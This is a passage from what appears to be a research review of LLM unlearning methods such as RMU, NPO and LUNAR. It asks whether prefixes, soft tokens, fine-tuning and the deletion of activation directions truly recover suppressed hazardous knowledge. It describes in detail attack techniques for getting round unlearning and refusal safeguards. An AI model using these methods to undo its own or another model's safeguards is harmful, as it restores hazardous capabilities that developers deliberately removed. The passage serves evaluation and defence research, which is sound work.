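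Prompt format is another possible cause. One prefix found by Łucki and colleagues gave 51.4% accuracy with the chat template and 31.2% without it. If the rerun used one format to search for prefixes and another to test them, an effective prefix could have appeared not to work. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

Some results on Llama may be due to the particular model tested. The RMU version of Llama in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* lost about 20 points on MMLU, so it may have had less ability left for a prefix to restore. This loss cannot explain the disagreement over Zephyr, where RMU lowered MMLU scores by about one point in both studies.

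RMU can seem vulnerable or robust to the same attack depending on how researchers score its answers. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on their harmless background text and scored it in two ways. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 30.9% to 48.1%, recovering 83% of the gap to the original model's 51.8%. The score for its written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24 out of 10, recovering 9% of the gap to the original's 5.92. Most of the written answers were still a single repeated token.

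When the team zeroed the layer that RMU had corrupted before fine-tuning the model, the pattern changed. The score for written answers rose to 4.84, but multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%. RMU's noise can therefore spoil a model's writing even when the model can again pick the right option. Conversely, Łucki and colleagues found prefixes that made the RMU model write fluent, confident answers to WMDP questions, many of them wrong.

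Differences in scoring don't explain the failed rerun either, since both teams took the most probable option letter as the answer. A prefix that brings multiple-choice accuracy to 53.9% shows that a text prompt can elicit the knowledge, but this scoring doesn't test whether the model can explain it usefully to an attacker.

A failed attack sets only a lower limit on what a better one could recover, so the successful prefix is stronger evidence than the failures. It shows that text alone can undo much of RMU's effect on at least the public Zephyr model. Finding that prefix required the weights of both the original and the unlearned model, which a chat user would not have. The altered questions suggest that an attacker does not always need the target model's weights. Łucki and colleagues prepared them on Zephyr, and the same questions raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral, a different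 and larger model, by up to 29%.

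## Does a recovered answer prove that the knowledge was still there?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that an attack that restores an unlearned model's test score may have added the knowledge itself, so the restored score does not prove that the knowledge was still in the weights. Their main example is the optimised prefix that Łucki and colleagues used to raise an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 53.9%.

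### Could the prefix contain the answers?

The objection starts from an estimate of how much information a prefix can carry. Each of its 100 tokens comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the whole prefix can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Naming one of four options takes two bits. Supplying the right option for 55% of about 1,300 questions would therefore take

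$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

The prefix can hold that much information, so Feng and colleagues conclude that it may already contain enough to produce the score. The true requirement is even lower, because guessing alone gets 25% of the questions right. By a standard result in information theory, about 380 bits would in principle be enough to raise accuracy from 25% to 55%.

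The prefix has room for the answers, but it could contain them only if the search had some source of information about them. Łucki and colleagues optimised each prefix on only six questions, whose correct letters amount to 12 bits. They collected at least 24 prefixes, so choosing the best one by its test score would add about five bits. They also optimised the prefixes to match the activations of the original model, which has the knowledge, but only on those six questions. It is hard to see how those activations could reveal the answers to the other 1,267.

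Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, meaning it had largely memorised the test. They then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on this copy. When they gave the prefix to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on the test, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

That model had not undergone unlearning, so the prefix must have added 14 points for some reason other than undoing it. The experiment doesn't show that the prefix supplied answers, because the search again used only a handful of questions. A small model that scores 39.9% may be bad at multiple-choice tests, and the prefix may have helped it with the format. Optimising a second prefix on a copy that had not memorised the test would help distinguish these explanations. If that prefix worked equally well, the gain would not have depended on the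 memorised answers. Feng and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

### Clues in the test

Better test-taking is a more plausible rival explanation than hidden answers, because the WMDP options contain many clues to the correct answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42% for the same strategy, and also reports that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct.

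Both teams also tried leaving out the questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that three language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 biology questions from the options alone. In the other study, a small Gemma model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orderings of the options. For 39 of these, it still chose correctly in every ordering without the question.

A model that scores 30% is therefore not using the clues. Unlearning has suppressed its ability to use them as well as any knowledge, and an attack might restore only that ability. This could fully explain the result for the NPO model, which scores 46.0% under the prefix attack, no better than picking the longest option. The RMU model's 53.9% is higher, but a model that combined several clues might reach it.

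*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked for this effect in 28 cybersecurity questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which an attack raised accuracy (52%), and in one of the other seven (14%). With so few questions, this result is only suggestive.

Clues cannot easily explain the strongest result against RMU. Łucki and colleagues restored the original model's full score by deleting the directions of RMU's noise, which they found without searching for correct answers. A model that had lost its knowledge of biology and kept only its test-taking skill should not score as well as one that had both. The case that RMU hides knowledge therefore doesn't depend on the prefix.

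O'Brien and colleagues provide a useful control for other attacks. They filtered text on hazardous biology out of the training data and trained models from scratch, so there should have been little for an attack to recover. They then searched for changes to the models' activations that would produce correct answers on 32 questions. When they tested the same changes on other questions, multiple-choice accuracy rose by a surprising amount.

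The attack failed on a cloze version of the test, in which the prompt lists no options and evaluators compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions from the attack. In an unlearned model, the same gain on the multiple-choice test would have looked like recovered knowledge.

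### Soft tokens

Some attacks can make a model output almost anything. A model converts each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers. An attacker with the model's weights can optimise such a vector directly, even if it corresponds to no real token. Researchers call the result a soft token and have used soft tokens to extract supposedly unlearned text.

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this on TOFU's invented authors. The table shows the average number of soft tokens Llama 2 7B needed to produce a chosen answer.

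| Version of the model | Soft tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 |
| Trained on them, then unlearned by one of seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the numbers varied widely between questions, so the experiment could have missed a small real difference. In a second, more decisive experiment, Chen and colleagues generated strings of random characters, which almost certainly appear in no training data, and searched for soft tokens that would make the models output them. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400.

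Soft tokens are powerful partly because they can hold a lot of information. In these models, each one is a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, so it can hold about 65,000 bits, compared with 15 for an ordinary token. A string of 150 random characters requires only about 1,000 bits. The attacker also knows the target text in advance and optimises a separate attack for each target. Chen and colleagues compare this to fine-tuning a model on one sentence and then being surprised that it can repeat the sentence. Success with such an attack is therefore not evidence that the model had retained the text.

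The prefix that Łucki and colleagues found differs from soft tokens because it consists of real tokens and they tested it almost entirely on questions not used in the search. Most of the suffixes that Yuan and colleagues optimised are closer to soft tokens, because their search used the correct answers as its target.

### Picking a letter and writing an answer

Even without any injected knowledge, a multiple-choice score can exaggerate what an attack recovers. Feng and colleagues scored the prefix attack at 53.9% when they took the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer, but at 26.3% when they checked the answers the model wrote itself. The prefix had barely improved those written answers.

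Fine-tuning unlearned models produced a similar gap. Accuracy returned to about the original level when measured by the probabilities of the answer letters, but not by the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially for NPO.

A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that an attack is dangerous. RMU's noise can also spoil a model's writing, so a poor written answer is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

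One way to test written answers while limiting what the attacker supplies is to compare lengths. The adversarial compression ratio divides the length of a text $y$ by the length of the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model produce it:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

If a 10-token suffix produces a 25-token answer, the ratio of answer length to suffix length is 2.5, and the suffix is unlikely to have contained the whole answer. Feng and colleagues searched for such suffixes for 100 biology questions. The median ratio was 2.50 for the original Zephyr-7B, 1.58 after unlearning with NPO and 1.25 after unlearning with RMU. By this measure, both methods made the answers harder to extract, and RMU had the larger effect.

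RMU's median matched the original model's 1.67 in chemistry, which neither method had targeted, so the lower figure in biology was not a sign of general damage. The ratio itself is harder to interpret than these comparisons because a model can complete predictable English without knowing any biology.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers set an "injection budget", a fixed limit on how much information an attack may add, and report results for several answer formats. The budget is hard to enforce because the bit estimate for the prefix is the most information that 100 tokens could carry. A limit based on that estimate would rule out a long prefix even if it contained no answers.

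### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids most of this difficulty. They divided a set of facts into five groups of 157 and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that were independent of each other, so that learning when Pac-Man came out, for example, doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If retraining on four groups brings back facts in the fifth, those facts must still have been in the weights.

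They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference, and training on random wrong answers. The four sets of facts were twentieth-century dates, questions from MMLU, the 785 of 3,260 WMDP questions that remained after they removed those that might help answer others, and the birth years of invented people.

In every test where unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. On the historical dates, retraining recovered much of what RMU was meant to remove even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%, the level of guessing.

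The invented birth years provide the best evidence because they allow a control. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned any of these years. Its accuracy on the fifth group never exceeded 31.2%. Retraining can teach a model the question format and a few tricks, but here these added about six points at most. There was no such control for WMDP, where retraining might have taught the model to prefer long options.

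Retraining on some facts could fail to bring back others if unlearning had hidden each fact separately. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years using only the first half of its layers. They then trained only the second half to hide some people's years while keeping other people's. Accuracy on the hidden years was 32% before retraining and 92% after. Retraining can therefore detect at least one kind of fact-by-fact hiding, but Deeb and Roger warn that it might miss facts hidden in different parts of a model.

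The design also depends on the facts being independent, which is not true of every benchmark. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions it had not seen.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained on all the TOFU authors except those in the forget set often gave correct written answers to questions about the missing authors, including some answers that seemed hard to guess. The invented authors probably resemble one another enough for a model to infer facts about one from the rest. Retraining an unlearned model on the remaining TOFU authors may therefore teach it some of the forgotten answers.

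### Measuring how much training teaches

Instead of keeping facts apart, researchers could try to measure how much a model learns from the retraining itself. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's surprise at the $i$-th correct answer just before it trains on that answer, and let $L_{\text{test}}$ be the finished model's average surprise at new answers. For $n$ training examples, the excess description length is

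$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Suppose a model trains on 100 four-option questions. It starts by guessing, with a loss of two bits per answer, and finishes at half a bit. If its loss drops to half a bit after only ten questions, the total loss above that final level is about 15 bits. If its loss falls steadily over all 100, the total is about 75. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the first the model needed much less information from the data, as one would expect if it already had the knowledge.

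Learning the answer format produces a separate drop in surprise early in training, so researchers can in principle distinguish it from learning the subject. A small total still doesn't prove that the knowledge was already there, because one example can sometimes reveal a general rule. Donoway and colleagues develop the measure with proofs and toy models, but it would need testing on models with a known history of unlearning before researchers could use it to settle a disputed case.

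### Removal or general damage?

A failed attack can also mislead. If retraining doesn't bring an answer back, the model may have lost the knowledge, or it may have lost the ability to answer anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) addresses this by looking at where unlearning changes a model. The method measures how strongly a small change to each weight would affect the model's predictions on a given kind of text, and compares the results before and after unlearning.

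They make the comparison for hazardous text, related material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. The related material serves the same purpose as the boundary questions in WMDP++. The table shows the size of the change for three methods applied to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Hazardous text | Related safe text | General text | TRIAGE class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | Partially localized |
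| NPO | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% | Collateral dominant |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | Globally destructive |

A fourth class, "no-op", covers methods that barely change the model. RMU was the only one of 12 methods to affect hazardous text more than its surroundings, and the difference was within the margin of error. A method's class also depends on the model, since RMU counted as a no-op on Qwen3-32B and as collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B.

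Ataee and Triantafillou then retrained 11 of the unlearned models. Those in the partially localized and collateral dominant classes regained between 5.9 and 30.2 percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions, and the RMU model regained 27.4. Three of the globally destructive ones regained at most 1.2 points. The general abilities of the gradient ascent model had collapsed, yet gradient ascent would look like the best method for removing knowledge if retraining were the only test.

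TRIAGE helps rule out such false successes, but it cannot prove that a success is real. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that a change in sensitivity could mean that unlearning removed the knowledge, suppressed it or only changed how the model expresses it. Their retraining results include no method that substantially reduced hazardous knowledge, left the rest of the model working and then resisted recovery.

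### Knowledge supplied by the user

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even perfect removal would not stop a model from helping with a forbidden task, because a user can put the missing knowledge in the prompt. The paper calls reintroducing unlearned knowledge this way "ununlearning".

They illustrate the idea with animals. A model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely, a user can explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", and the model would no longer understand zebras. Knowledge of dangerous chemistry depends on knowledge of ordinary chemistry in much the same way.

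The problem would remain even if a method removed the influence of every document about tigers, which would meet the classical definition of unlearning exactly. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect too, because an attacker can split a forbidden task into questions that look harmless.

Their paper makes a conceptual argument without experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues later tested the idea on their own filtered models. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, although they had never learned the material in training. Models with circuit breakers mostly failed to use the abstract. Suppression can therefore block knowledge that a user supplies, which removal alone cannot do. Fine-tuning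 a model and then giving it the abstract defeated every protection they tried.

How much this matters depends on what the user has to supply. Someone who can paste in the complete answer gains little from getting it back, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for a document doesn't need a model to find it. The danger is greater when a few public facts let the model work out something the user could not. Evaluators should therefore compare what the attacker supplies with what the model returns. By that standard, a prefix optimised on six questions that raises accuracy on more than a thousand others is worrying whatever the source of the improvement, provided it reflects real knowledge.

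### Which of these problems affect jailbreak tests?

Jailbreak researchers seldom need to prove that the model already had the knowledge, but they do need to check whether the content of a harmful answer came from the model or from the attack. An attack that optimises its input to produce one particular harmful text could succeed even on a model that has no knowledge of the subject, just as soft tokens can make a model output random strings. GCG normally avoids this problem because it optimises only for an agreeable opening, and the model has to generate the rest. However, if an attack uses another model to rewrite prompts, that model can add harmful details, which the target model then repeats.

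The gap between choosing the right letter on a multiple-choice question and writing out the answer resembles the jailbreak tax, which evaluators measure by comparing the same model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak. Unlearning researchers don't have such a simple baseline, because they would need a copy of the model that had never learned the hazardous material.

A model trained to refuse may decline to work with a hazardous document that a user pastes into the chat, because the request is still harmful. Unlearning alone removes the model's own knowledge but does not train it to decline such requests.

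## Do the same failure modes explain both weaknesses?

Wei and colleagues proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalization to explain why prompts get past refusal, not why unlearned knowledge comes back. Researchers who attack unlearned models usually say instead that training hid the knowledge and left it in the weights. Together, the two lines of research offer four explanations that could apply to both weaknesses:

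- The capability stays in the weights behind a gate, meaning whatever training added to keep it out of the model's answers.
- The gate responds to fewer hazardous contexts than the model understands.
- The gate is shallow and depends on a few directions, neurons or tokens.
- The model's objectives compete, and the attacker tips the balance.

All four can be true of the same model.

### A capability behind a gate

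This explanation is almost certainly right for refusal. Deleting one direction from a model's activations brings back harmful answers, and the deletion cannot add the knowledge those answers require. Changing the format of a question can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The model usually refused some questions in open-ended form and never refused others, but its multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on both groups.

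Suppressing a model's output can leave its understanding intact. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into more interpretable features, to find a feature specific to French in Gemma 3. Suppressing that one feature kept the model from writing in French but didn't affect its understanding of French.

Unlearned models show a similar split for individual facts. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) applied RMU to geography facts in two Qwen3 models. After the deepest edits, the models ranked the right completion first for only 47% to 60% of facts. But when the researchers asked about each candidate separately and compared the probabilities of "Yes", the true answer came first every time. The facts survived even though these edits damaged other abilities more than the researchers'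 limits allowed.

A related test of refusal is less convincing. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test. When a list of candidate answers included the right one, the copies picked it 90.8% of the time. However, a much smaller model wrote the candidates, and across all 159 questions its most common answer was right slightly more often (85.2%) than the refusing models' choice (83.7%).

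A score can recover after an attack even if the attack has not exposed hidden knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou report a case in which retraining partly repaired a model that unlearning had badly damaged, instead of restoring the targeted knowledge. Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. In another of Proud and Fram's experiments, five models whose refusals had been removed by directional ablation named the right film director at most 46% of the time, but ranked the right name first among four options at least 94% of the time. The two tests used different questions, and the researchers had selected attacks that kept the ranking score high, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

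### Contexts the gate misses

Refusal can fail through mismatched generalization, as when a model answers a harmful request written in Base64 because its safety training didn't carry over to that format. But Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks work while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful, so in those cases the failure occurs after the model has detected the harm.

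RMU also depends on recognizing hazardous text. Łucki and colleagues weakened it with prefixes and small wording changes that kept it from reacting to such text. Irrelevant Hindi text likewise undoes most of ELM's effect.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Translating or rephrasing the questions recovered little from RMU, which would be surprising if only a narrow range of wording triggered its noise. Questions on harmless neighbouring topics also trigger the noise, yet an optimised prefix can still avoid triggering it.

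Missed contexts also cannot explain why tampering works. Directional ablation and fine-tuning restore answers to questions that the gate does respond to.

### A shallow gate

Refusal is easy to undo because it depends heavily on one direction in the model's activations and on the first few tokens of an answer. Some unlearning is just as easy to undo. Proud and Fram trained Qwen3-8B to lose the ability to program in Perl and tested it by running the programs it wrote. Editing a single layer cut the number of working programs by more than half in all five runs, with little damage to Python, Bash or general text. Fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost. Eight examples are far too few to teach a programming language, but the models had also kept nearly half of their original success rate, so the result is weak evidence about more thorough unlearning.

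Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, proposed an account of what the gate is made of. They measured how much each neuron contributes to the probability of a forgotten answer:

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}$$

Here $h$ is the neuron's activity, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$. The derivative shows how that probability would change if the activity rose slightly. A neuron promotes the answer if its $A$ is positive and suppresses it if its $A$ is negative.

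If unlearning erased a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. In most of the models, the negative contributions instead grew by more than the positive ones shrank. Unlearning had mainly added neurons that suppress the answer, which Yang and colleagues call "spurious unlearning neurons". Many of the neurons that promoted the answer still did so. This would explain relearning, because further training can disturb the suppressing neurons and let the original ones determine the answer again.

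A second measurement supports this account. Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether a model's middle and later layers favoured the right answer or a random wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, some layers favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time. A model that had lost the fact would favour the right answer about half the time, so being wrong this consistently requires information about the answer.

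Their relearning results are harder to interpret. They fine-tuned unlearned Llama 3.2 models on a tenth of the forgotten facts about celebrities and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose from zero to 68% after gradient ascent, 53% after RMU and 18% after NPO. But the questions had three options, and accuracy started at zero only because the team had left out every question the model still answered correctly. Random changes to the answers would therefore raise accuracy towards 33%. The results for gradient ascent and RMU are well above that, but the result for NPO isn't evidence of recovery. Neither are the Llama results after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, which ranged from 13% to 33%.

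Yang and colleagues also tested the cause by modifying gradient difference to penalize new suppressors. The penalty reduced accuracy after the same attack from 48% to 15%, which suggests that the suppressors had contributed to the recovery.

In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, went further and named this "shallow alignment" as the root cause of relearning. Their method multiplies the update to each weight by

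$$M = \frac{1}{1 + \beta h}$$

Here $h$ is 0 if the weight already promoted the hazardous output and 1 if it did not. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 20$, a weight that could become a suppressor receives about 5% of its normal update, while one that promotes the output receives the full update. A second factor protects weights that matter for general knowledge.

The researchers applied the method to WMDP knowledge and to harmful requests combined with jailbreaks. In the jailbreak test on Qwen2.5-3B, later fine-tuning reduced the refusal rate from 91.0% to 88.6%. Without the block on suppressors, the rate fell from 90.5% to 81.2%. This suggests that suppressors can make both refusals and knowledge unlearning fragile. The evidence is indirect, though, because these refusals came from unlearning harmful answers rather than from ordinary safety training.

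The same results are evidence that suppressors are not the only root cause. CIR, an earlier unlearning method, keeps its updates away from features that harmful and ordinary text share, but does not target suppressors. Its refusal rate fell only from 90.5% to 89.5%. On WMDP biology with Llama 3 8B, retraining raised accuracy by 1.0 point after CIR and by 0.6 points after the new method, which uses CIR's loss for this task. Suppressors are probably one cause of relearning, but a method can resist relearning without targeting them.

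"Shallow" also covers properties that do not always go together, since a refusal that doesn't depend on one direction can still be easy to train away. Proud and Fram trained some models to refuse with the refusal direction removed from their activations. Under directional ablation, these models still refused at least 89% of the time, while models with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. But eight steps of fine-tuning were enough to break refusal in both kinds of model.

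### Objectives that compete

Competing objectives explain an attack only if the model could comply and its training pushes it both to comply and to refuse. Refusal training creates this situation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* identifies the instruction to reply with a single letter as the part of a multiple-choice prompt that prevents refusal. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused, adding this instruction cut the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal from about 50% to 5%.

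Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters raised the probability of the refusal word from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete directly with refusing, although the effect was modest and did not appear in Qwen3-8B.

An agreeable opening can make a model more likely to comply, but this helps an attacker much less against RMU. RMU does not work by making the model refuse, so its noise remains even when the model fully complies.

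Some unlearning methods, however, teach the model to refuse. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) trained models to prefer replies drawn from 100 variations on "I don't know", which it translated for tests in other languages. If such a model still has the forgotten answer, its training to answer questions conflicts with its training to decline that question. Role-play and refusal suppression should then work better on it than on an RMU model. A test of this prediction should follow *Open-MMUnlearning* and count a jailbreak as successful only if it recovers the correct forgotten answer.

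Switching an unlearning method from noise to refusal can take only a small change in training. *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a variant of RMU that pushes activations on hazardous text along a chosen direction, and compared a random direction with one related to refusal. On Llama 3 8B, WMDP accuracy fell by similar amounts, from 58.7% to 34.0% with the random direction and 31.8% with the refusal direction. The share of harmless instructions the model refused rose from 3.8% to 4.8% with the random direction and to 100% with the refusal direction. Dang and colleagues accept that both versions may only mask the knowledge.

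Objectives also compete during unlearning, because the forget loss and the retain loss pull shared weights in different directions. When Proud and Fram used RMU on every layer to remove Perl, three of five runs damaged Bash too much before they reached the target for Perl. In a separate set of five runs with Bash added to the retain set, all five still damaged Bash too much before reaching that target. This conflict affects every kind of unlearning and helps explain why developers stop before removing everything, but not why a particular prompt later brings the knowledge back.

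### Does unlearning work through refusal?

If unlearning hid knowledge behind the model's ordinary refusal mechanism, removing that mechanism should bring the knowledge back. In 2026, a researcher tested this on six public versions of the Llama 3 8B chat model, each unlearned with a different method. The methods were RMU, NPO and gradient difference; ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, variants designed to withstand later fine-tuning; and IDK-AP, which trains a model to say "I don't know". Before unlearning, the model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology benchmark.

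The researcher first looked for a refusal direction in each checkpoint and checked it on harmful requests not used to find it. In a second test, the researcher deleted a forget-set direction, found by comparing the original and unlearned models on hazardous text, as Arditi and Chughtai had done for RMU. In a third, the researcher fine-tuned each checkpoint on school mathematics. The last two columns show how much of the gap was recovered.

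| Checkpoint | Refusal-direction test | Forget-set direction deleted | Mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Deletion only partly reduced refusals | 57% | 92% |
| ILU-RMU | Refusals fell from 98% to 0%, with no knowledge recovered | 61% | 61% |
| NPO | Output too garbled to measure refusal | 64% | 48% |
| NPO-ILU | Output too garbled to measure refusal | None confirmed | 37% |
| Gradient difference | Output too garbled to interpret | None confirmed | 59% |
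| IDK-AP | Almost no refusals to remove | 19% | 14% |

Only ILU-RMU had a clean refusal direction. Deleting it ended refusals but did not improve the WMDP score, and the statistical margin ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Deleting the forget-set direction from the same checkpoint raised the WMDP score from 34.3% to 57.9%. Refusal and unlearning therefore seem to work through different mechanisms in this model.

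Geometry gives a reason to expect this. Dang and colleagues show that a random direction is almost certainly close to a right angle to any given concept's direction. If $u$ is a unit vector drawn evenly from all directions in $d$ dimensions, and $r$ is a fixed unit vector, then for all but the smallest values of $\epsilon$

$$\Pr\big(|u^\top r| > \epsilon\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

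Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the chance that the overlap exceeds 0.1 is less than three in a billion. Deleting the refusal direction would then remove almost none of the noise.

However, the use of a multiple-choice test weakens this result. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, deleting the refusal direction from an ordinary model also left its choice of letter essentially unchanged. The null result for ILU-RMU shows that refusal did not lower its multiple-choice score, but leaves open whether refusal blocked written answers.

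The other recoveries should also be interpreted cautiously. Fine-tuning the gradient difference checkpoint raised its MMLU score from 24.9% to 54.7%, so its gain on WMDP probably came from a general repair of the model. The NPO checkpoint wrote incoherent text whatever the input, even after its WMDP score had more than doubled. RMU recovered almost fully after training on mathematics, although *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* had found that RMU resisted such training better than NPO.

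The researcher also read a sample of the explanations for answers that had changed after the deletions. Only 40% of the explanations for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU gave sound reasoning for the correct option. The rest failed to support the chosen letter or contradicted it. Even on questions these models had answered correctly all along, only 60% to 63% of explanations were sound, so much of the poor reasoning came from the checkpoints themselves rather than the recovery.

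The study is small. It covered one base model and one checkpoint per method, and its main conclusion about refusal depends on a single checkpoint. The percentages it reports for reasoning are all consistent with samples of about 30 answers.

### LUNAR, where the gate is a refusal

LUNAR is an unlearning method that redirects activations on forget-set questions towards a region where the model says it doesn't know. It does this by retraining a single weight matrix. In another 2026 test, a researcher applied it to Llama 2 7B using a benchmark of invented legal contracts, then compared the matrix before and after. The change was nearly rank one, which means that its effect on an input $x$ was approximately

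$$W'x \approx Wx + \sigma\,(v^\top x)\,u$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, $W'$ is the retrained one, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the change. The product $v^\top x$ measures how closely the input matches the direction $v$, and the edit adds the direction $u$ to the output in proportion to that match. In effect, $v$ detects a forgotten question and $u$ produces the "I don't know".

Deleting the main direction of this change raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from about 5% to 100%. The researcher then repeated the attack without the original weights or knowledge of which layer LUNAR had changed. He or she found the layer and a nearly identical direction just by comparing activations on questions the model refused with those on questions it answered. Deleting half of that direction's contribution raised accuracy to 45%.

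The forgotten answers also appeared occasionally without any tampering. A single try was right about 5% of the time, but at least one of 16 tries was right for about 30% of questions. Reinforcement learning then raised single-try accuracy to 60%, mostly by changing earlier layers so that activations bypassed the edit. The training may have supplied some information, because it rewarded replies that resembled the correct answer. The deletions did not carry that risk, so they are stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there.

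LUNAR thus behaves much more like refusal training than ILU-RMU does. The contracts were synthetic and LUNAR edited only one layer, so real knowledge, or knowledge unlearned by editing several layers, might be harder to recover.

### Safety training under another name?

Łucki and colleagues equate unlearning with safety training because the two share four weaknesses: dependence on individual directions, dependence on small sets of critical neurons, quick recovery of suppressed capabilities after unrelated fine-tuning, and vulnerability to universal adversarial strings. An attacker exploits most of these through the weights, and the argument is strong for attackers with that access.

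The opposing view is that refusal controls whether a model answers, while unlearning disrupts its ability to answer. This view explains why RMU resists prefilling and the logit lens much better than refusal training does, and why the circuit-breaker models that O'Brien and colleagues tested mostly failed to use knowledge supplied in the prompt.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, apply the same distinction to models that process images and text. They argue that refusal-based unlearning leaves answers recoverable through multiple-choice questions, while methods that suppress answers lead models to invent facts. Their method therefore trains forgetting and refusal separately.

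They also say that a model should not rank the correct answer last, because an attacker could reverse the ranking. Yet on the smallest of their three models, accuracy on forgotten multiple-choice questions fell from 49.2% to 1.7%, far below chance. Unless the model was declining to choose, it probably still had information about which answer was correct.

RMU disrupts a model's ability to use knowledge without removing it, so the model can resist ordinary jailbreaks but still fail against an attacker who deletes RMU's noise. Łucki and colleagues are right that the knowledge often survives, though their critics correctly note that a chat user faces a different obstacle. It is more useful to distinguish methods that teach a model to decline from methods that stop it from processing the material, since the label "unlearning" covers both.

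Some methods don't fit neatly into either group. NPO's forget loss contains no refusals, and models trained with it often give a wrong answer instead of declining, though Au and colleagues group it with DPO and LUNAR as a method that uses refusal to suppress data.

| Explanation | Refusal training | Refusal-style unlearning (LUNAR, IDK-AP) | Noise-based unlearning (RMU) | Probability-based unlearning (gradient difference, NPO, ELM) |
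|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capability stays behind a gate | Strong evidence | Strong for LUNAR, weak for IDK-AP | Strong, especially for biology in Zephyr-7B | Often likely, but general damage complicates the tests |
| The gate misses hazardous contexts | Strong for codes and rare languages, but some jailbreaks work after the model recognises harm | Little direct evidence | Mixed, because optimised prefixes work but translation mostly fails | Strong for ELM, which irrelevant text undoes |
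| The gate is shallow | Strong, though removing one direction does not remove every safeguard | Strong for LUNAR, whose change is nearly rank one | Strong, because deleting a few directions restores most answers | Mixed, because suppressors appear but NPO's effect spreads across layers |
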